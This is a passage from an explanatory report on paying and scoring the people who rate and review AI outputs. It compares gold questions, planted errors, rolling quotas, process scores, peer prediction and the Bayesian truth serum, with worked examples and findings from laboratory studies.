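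Gao and colleagues showed that raters paid for matching each other can settle on a worthless cue. They also proved that scoring raters only against expert checks requires fewer checks than the alternatives they examined, which add payments for matching peers. In the invented example used earlier, careful reading costs a rater one cent per pair. Careful readers match each other on 80% of pairs, and someone who picks the longer answer matches a careful reader on 60%. If raters earn a dollar for matching the expert, who also reads carefully, then careful reading earns an average of 20 cents more on each checked pair, so it is worth the effort once the employer checks more than 5% of pairs.

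Now suppose the platform also pays ten cents for matching a peer on every unchecked pair. If the other raters all pick the longer answer, a careful reader earns an average of four cents less on each of those pairs than someone who does the same. The employer would have to check more than about 21% of pairs for careful reading to pay better.

Gao and colleagues report that a similar scheme worked over three years in a large class whose students graded each other's work, with teaching assistants as the trusted graders. No published trial appears to have used it to pay overseers of AI.

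Raters may still try to learn the checker's tastes, as workers do in Prendergast's model, so the employer should rotate checkers and hide their identities. Removing names also makes it harder for colleagues to protect each other, which reviewers at Court T did. For reviewers, the employer should sample overrides and acceptances at the same rate, so that neither kind of error is more likely to be found.

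Paying people to predict an expert's view can work when they trust the expert. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* describes a trial with 1,284 people who answered forecasting questions. One group earned more for predicting what proven forecasters would say. This group was more accurate than people with no such incentive, and about as accurate as people paid according to what actually happened. They may have assumed that the best way to predict a good forecaster was to work out the right answer.

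### Planting errors in AI outputs

For reviewers, the equivalent of a gold question is an AI output with a deliberate mistake. The employer mixes these outputs into the queue and counts how many of the mistakes each reviewer catches. Unlike an approval rate, this count falls when hurried reviewers let errors through.

The employer must also count how often each reviewer rejects good outputs, since someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error. The planted errors should also vary, because a reviewer who learns that they are always arithmetic errors may stop looking for invented references.

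Small samples can mislead here too. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. A ranking based on so few errors would mostly reflect luck. Planting many more may make reviewers more suspicious than usual, and the test would then overstate how alert they are in ordinary work.

The employer must also remove each planted error before it affects anyone. If the benefits officer approves a fake refusal, the system has to stop the letter from going out. Skitka and colleagues used planned failures of an automated aid to measure what students missed in a flight simulation, but they didn't test whether paying people for catches makes them more careful. Paying overseers of AI for catching planted errors remains a proposal.

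### Rolling periods and weights for difficulty

Fixed deadlines encourage people to rush just before them, as Croatian judges did at the end of the month and American federal judges did before the six-month list. A rolling period has no last day to rush before. Suppose a reviewer with a monthly quota of 240 outputs has finished 228 by the final afternoon. Skimming 12 more turns a failure into a pass, and the count returns to zero the next morning. If the employer instead looks at the total for the past 60 working days, about 720 outputs, those 12 change it by less than 2%, and they count just as much if the reviewer finishes them properly the next day.

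A rolling total doesn't help if the quota is too high for careful work, because it just spreads the rushing over the whole month. An overseer whose total stays close to the minimum may also feel mild pressure every day.

A plain count also rewards reviewers for choosing easy items, a problem that difficulty weights address. If a simple output takes three minutes to review and a difficult one takes fifteen, the employer can give them one point and five points, so that a careful reviewer gets the same score per minute on both. But a careless reviewer can skim a difficult output in three minutes and still get five points, so the weights increase the reward for rushing the hardest work. The employer would have to use more of its blind checks on difficult outputs.

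Someone other than the reviewer should set each item's weight before work begins. Otherwise reviewers can relabel easy items as difficult, much as some Chinese courts moved cases between procedures to improve their figures. Weighted points also didn't prevent the rush in Croatia. The evidence for both designs comes from courts, and nobody appears to have tested either on people who oversee AI.

### Scoring how a reviewer decided

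Outcomes can make a good decision look bad. If the benefits officer correctly judges that each of 100 refusals has a 70% chance of being wrong, and wrongful refusals are at least as harmful as wrongful grants, the officer should override them all. About 30 of those overrides will turn out to be mistakes. Error liability punishes the officer for them, even though a more careful person with the same information would also have overridden every refusal.

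A process score measures whether the officer read the relevant evidence, checked the point that decided the case, and gave a reason consistent with the file. The assessor should not know how the case turned out, because a bad result will make the work look careless. Lerner and Tetlock found that scoring the process encourages more careful thought than judging results alone.

Not every outcome score is harmful. Accountability for accuracy helped Skitka's students, who had reliable gauges to check. Scoring outcomes is reasonable when careful work reliably leads to the right answer, for example when a reviewer checks whether a cited study exists. Scoring the process suits judgments that remain uncertain after all the checks.

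Reviewers can also fake a process by opening documents without reading them or pasting the same reason into every file. An assessor with little time may count visible steps, as court graders in China counted typing errors. A useful process score therefore takes an expert's time. Process scoring is also another design with no published test on overseers of AI.

### Recording doubt, and keeping some numbers out of pay

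Platforms can let raters say that both answers are acceptable or that they can't judge, and can ask how confident they are. They can then leave these responses out of any agreement score. Some raters may use "can't judge" to skip work. Gold questions can partly check for this, because "can't judge" should be rare on items where the correct answer is nearly certain.

An employer that wants to reward accurate confidence ratings can use a scoring rule under which raters do best, on average, by reporting their true confidence. One such rule sets the penalty at the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if the rater was right and 0 if not. Suppose Dana is 70% sure of her choice. Her expected penalty is 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.30 if she claims to be certain and 0.25 if she says 50%. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, honesty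 is still the best strategy under such rules when the employer checks only some of the answers, but people who dislike risk may shift their reports away from their true confidence. Dana would also need to trust the expert who decides whether she was right.

Other numbers are most useful when no one's pay depends on them. A sudden fall in agreement may mean that the instructions are unclear, and a high override rate in one office may mean that the AI works badly there. China's prosecutors now use their figures this way, to choose which cases to reread. Feedback without penalties also sped up courts without lowering quality. But it is hard to keep the numbers from becoming targets again, as they did in Chinese courts after 2014. One untested safeguard would be to give managers only team totals, and give individual figures only to people who have no say over pay or dismissal.

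### Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum

When nobody can check an answer, an employer can only compare it with other people's answers. Peer prediction is a family of payment rules meant to reward honesty in such cases. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed a related method that rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, rather than the most common answers.

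Suppose raters must report whether a chatbot's answer contains a factual error, and they usually say there is one in 25% of answers. A rater who sees an error in a given answer expects 40% of the other raters to report one, while a rater who sees none expects 20% to. Three rules would pay the raters as follows.

- Plain matching pays ten cents when a rater's report matches a peer's.
- The peer prediction rule here pays 2.5 cents divided by the usual frequency of the report, so a match on "error" pays 10 cents and a match on "no error" pays about 3.3 cents.
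- The truth serum asks raters for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by the average predicted share (a geometric mean).

The table shows what each rater expects to earn if everyone else is honest. The truth serum figures assume that the rater's prediction comes true.

| Rule | What the rater saw | Reports "error" | Reports "no error" |
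|---|---|---|---|
| Plain matching | An error | 4 cents | 6 cents |
| Plain matching | No error | 2 cents | 8 cents |
| Peer prediction | An error | 4 cents | 2 cents |
| Peer prediction | No error | 2 cents | 2.7 cents |
| Truth serum | An error | +0.42 | −0.17 |
| Truth serum | No error | −0.14 | +0.06 |

Plain matching gives both raters a reason to report "no error". Under the other two rules, each rater expects a higher score for reporting honestly. These rules work because people treat their own view as evidence about everyone else's. The rater who saw an error expects 40% of people to report one, but expects the average prediction to be only about 26%, because those who saw nothing will guess lower. So that rater expects "error" to be more common than people predict. By the same reasoning, the rater who saw no error expects "no error" to be more common than people predict.

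Honesty is an equilibrium here because nobody gains by lying if everyone else tells the truth. But the rules compare reports only with other reports, so other equilibria exist. If everyone says "error" without reading, each rater earns ten cents under the peer prediction rule, while honest raters average about three. The platform can reduce this temptation by recalculating the frequencies, because when everyone says "error", its frequency becomes 100% and a match pays only 2.5 cents. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) presents a design in which the honest equilibrium pays more than any other, though the others still exist.

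Even that guarantee can fail when raters share an easy cue, and a chatbot now provides one for almost any question. Two raters who paste the same question into the same chatbot will usually agree. Zhang and colleagues propose to reward only agreement beyond what copying the chatbot would produce. The platform collects the chatbot's answers, then measures how often two raters' answers match on the same question and how often they match on different questions to which the chatbot gave the same answer. Raters who copy the chatbot match about equally often in both cases, so their score is close to zero. Raters who notice something the chatbot missed match more often on the same question, so they score higher.

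Zhang and colleagues compared the method with others on two sets of subjective labels, using simulated cheats. It was the most reliable at catching people who copy or guess on some items. It can't reliably catch someone who forms an honest opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's answer.

### What laboratory tests found

The sweets game tested peer prediction, and most players scored this way did not settle on honest answers. In the version where agreeing on M&M's paid best, players earned an average of $1.13 a round, more than the $0.91 they could have expected if everyone had been honest.

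The truth serum did better in its best-known test. In *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, Weaver and Prelec (2013) asked 133 people which names and terms on a list they recognised. A third of the items were invented. Some participants had a one-in-three chance of winning $25, while others knew that the money would go to the third with the highest truth-serum scores. Half of each group also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise.

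| | Invented items "recognised", random prize | Invented items "recognised", truth-serum prize |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for recognition | 20% | 14% |
| Ten cents per item recognised | 42% | 14% |

The truth serum removed the whole effect of the reward for exaggerating, while recognition of real items stayed at 57%. But the researchers had also told those participants that honest answers score higher and that an MIT professor had invented the method. The promise of higher scores may explain much of the result. In a later experiment, 27 people saw their payment after each item but were given no explanation of the method. They claimed to recognise fewer invented items over time, which suggests they learned from the payments. Overall, they still claimed to recognise 19% of the invented items, compared with 13% for an earlier group who had the explanation.

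*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* reviews more than 25 such methods and advises against using them yet, because the evidence is sparse and weak and most are too complicated to explain. It finds much better support for simply telling people that honesty pays. But that isn't always true, and raters who see their pay every week might stop believing it. A preregistered study, *Taking a Closer Look at the Bayesian Truth Serum* (2022), finds no significant difference between people scored with the truth serum and people given no incentive. It also finds weak evidence that asking people to predict others' answers changes their own.

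Under most scoring rules, honest raters do best on average, but a rater who needs a certain score to earn a bonus cares about the chance of reaching that score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* offers a newer rule, for questions with two possible answers, under which honesty gives the best chance of reaching any threshold. Chen, Feng and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, extend the idea to rankings, which developers also use to train chatbots. They tested their rule on artificial data and on people's rankings of sushi.

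### Choosing a design

No single design addresses every distortion, and most have never had a trial on the people who oversee AI.

| Design | Distortion it addresses | Main cost or weakness | Tested on overseers of AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated items | Random answers, without pressure to conform | Extra work; misses consistent shortcuts | No, only calculations on existing ratings |
| Ordinary-looking gold questions | Careless answers | A large stock of questions; little information about hard items | Partly, with 90 raters and no group without gold questions |
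| Blind re-review of a random sample | Conformity to peers; unequal detection of errors | Expert time | No |
| Planted errors | Hasty approval and deference to the AI | Many test items; risk of releasing a fake error | No |
| Rolling periods | Rushing before a deadline | Doesn't help if the quota is too high | No |
| Difficulty weights | Choosing easy items | Rewards skimming hard ones | No |
| Process scores | Fear of blame for reasonable decisions | Expert time; box-ticking | No |
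| Unpenalised doubt and dissent | Hidden minority views | Some raters may use it to skip work | No |
| Diagnostic measures kept out of pay | Padding the figures | Managers lose a way to apply pressure | No |
| Peer prediction and the truth serum | Hiding unusual views when nobody can check the answer | Hard to explain; raters can coordinate | No, only simulated cheats on labelling data |
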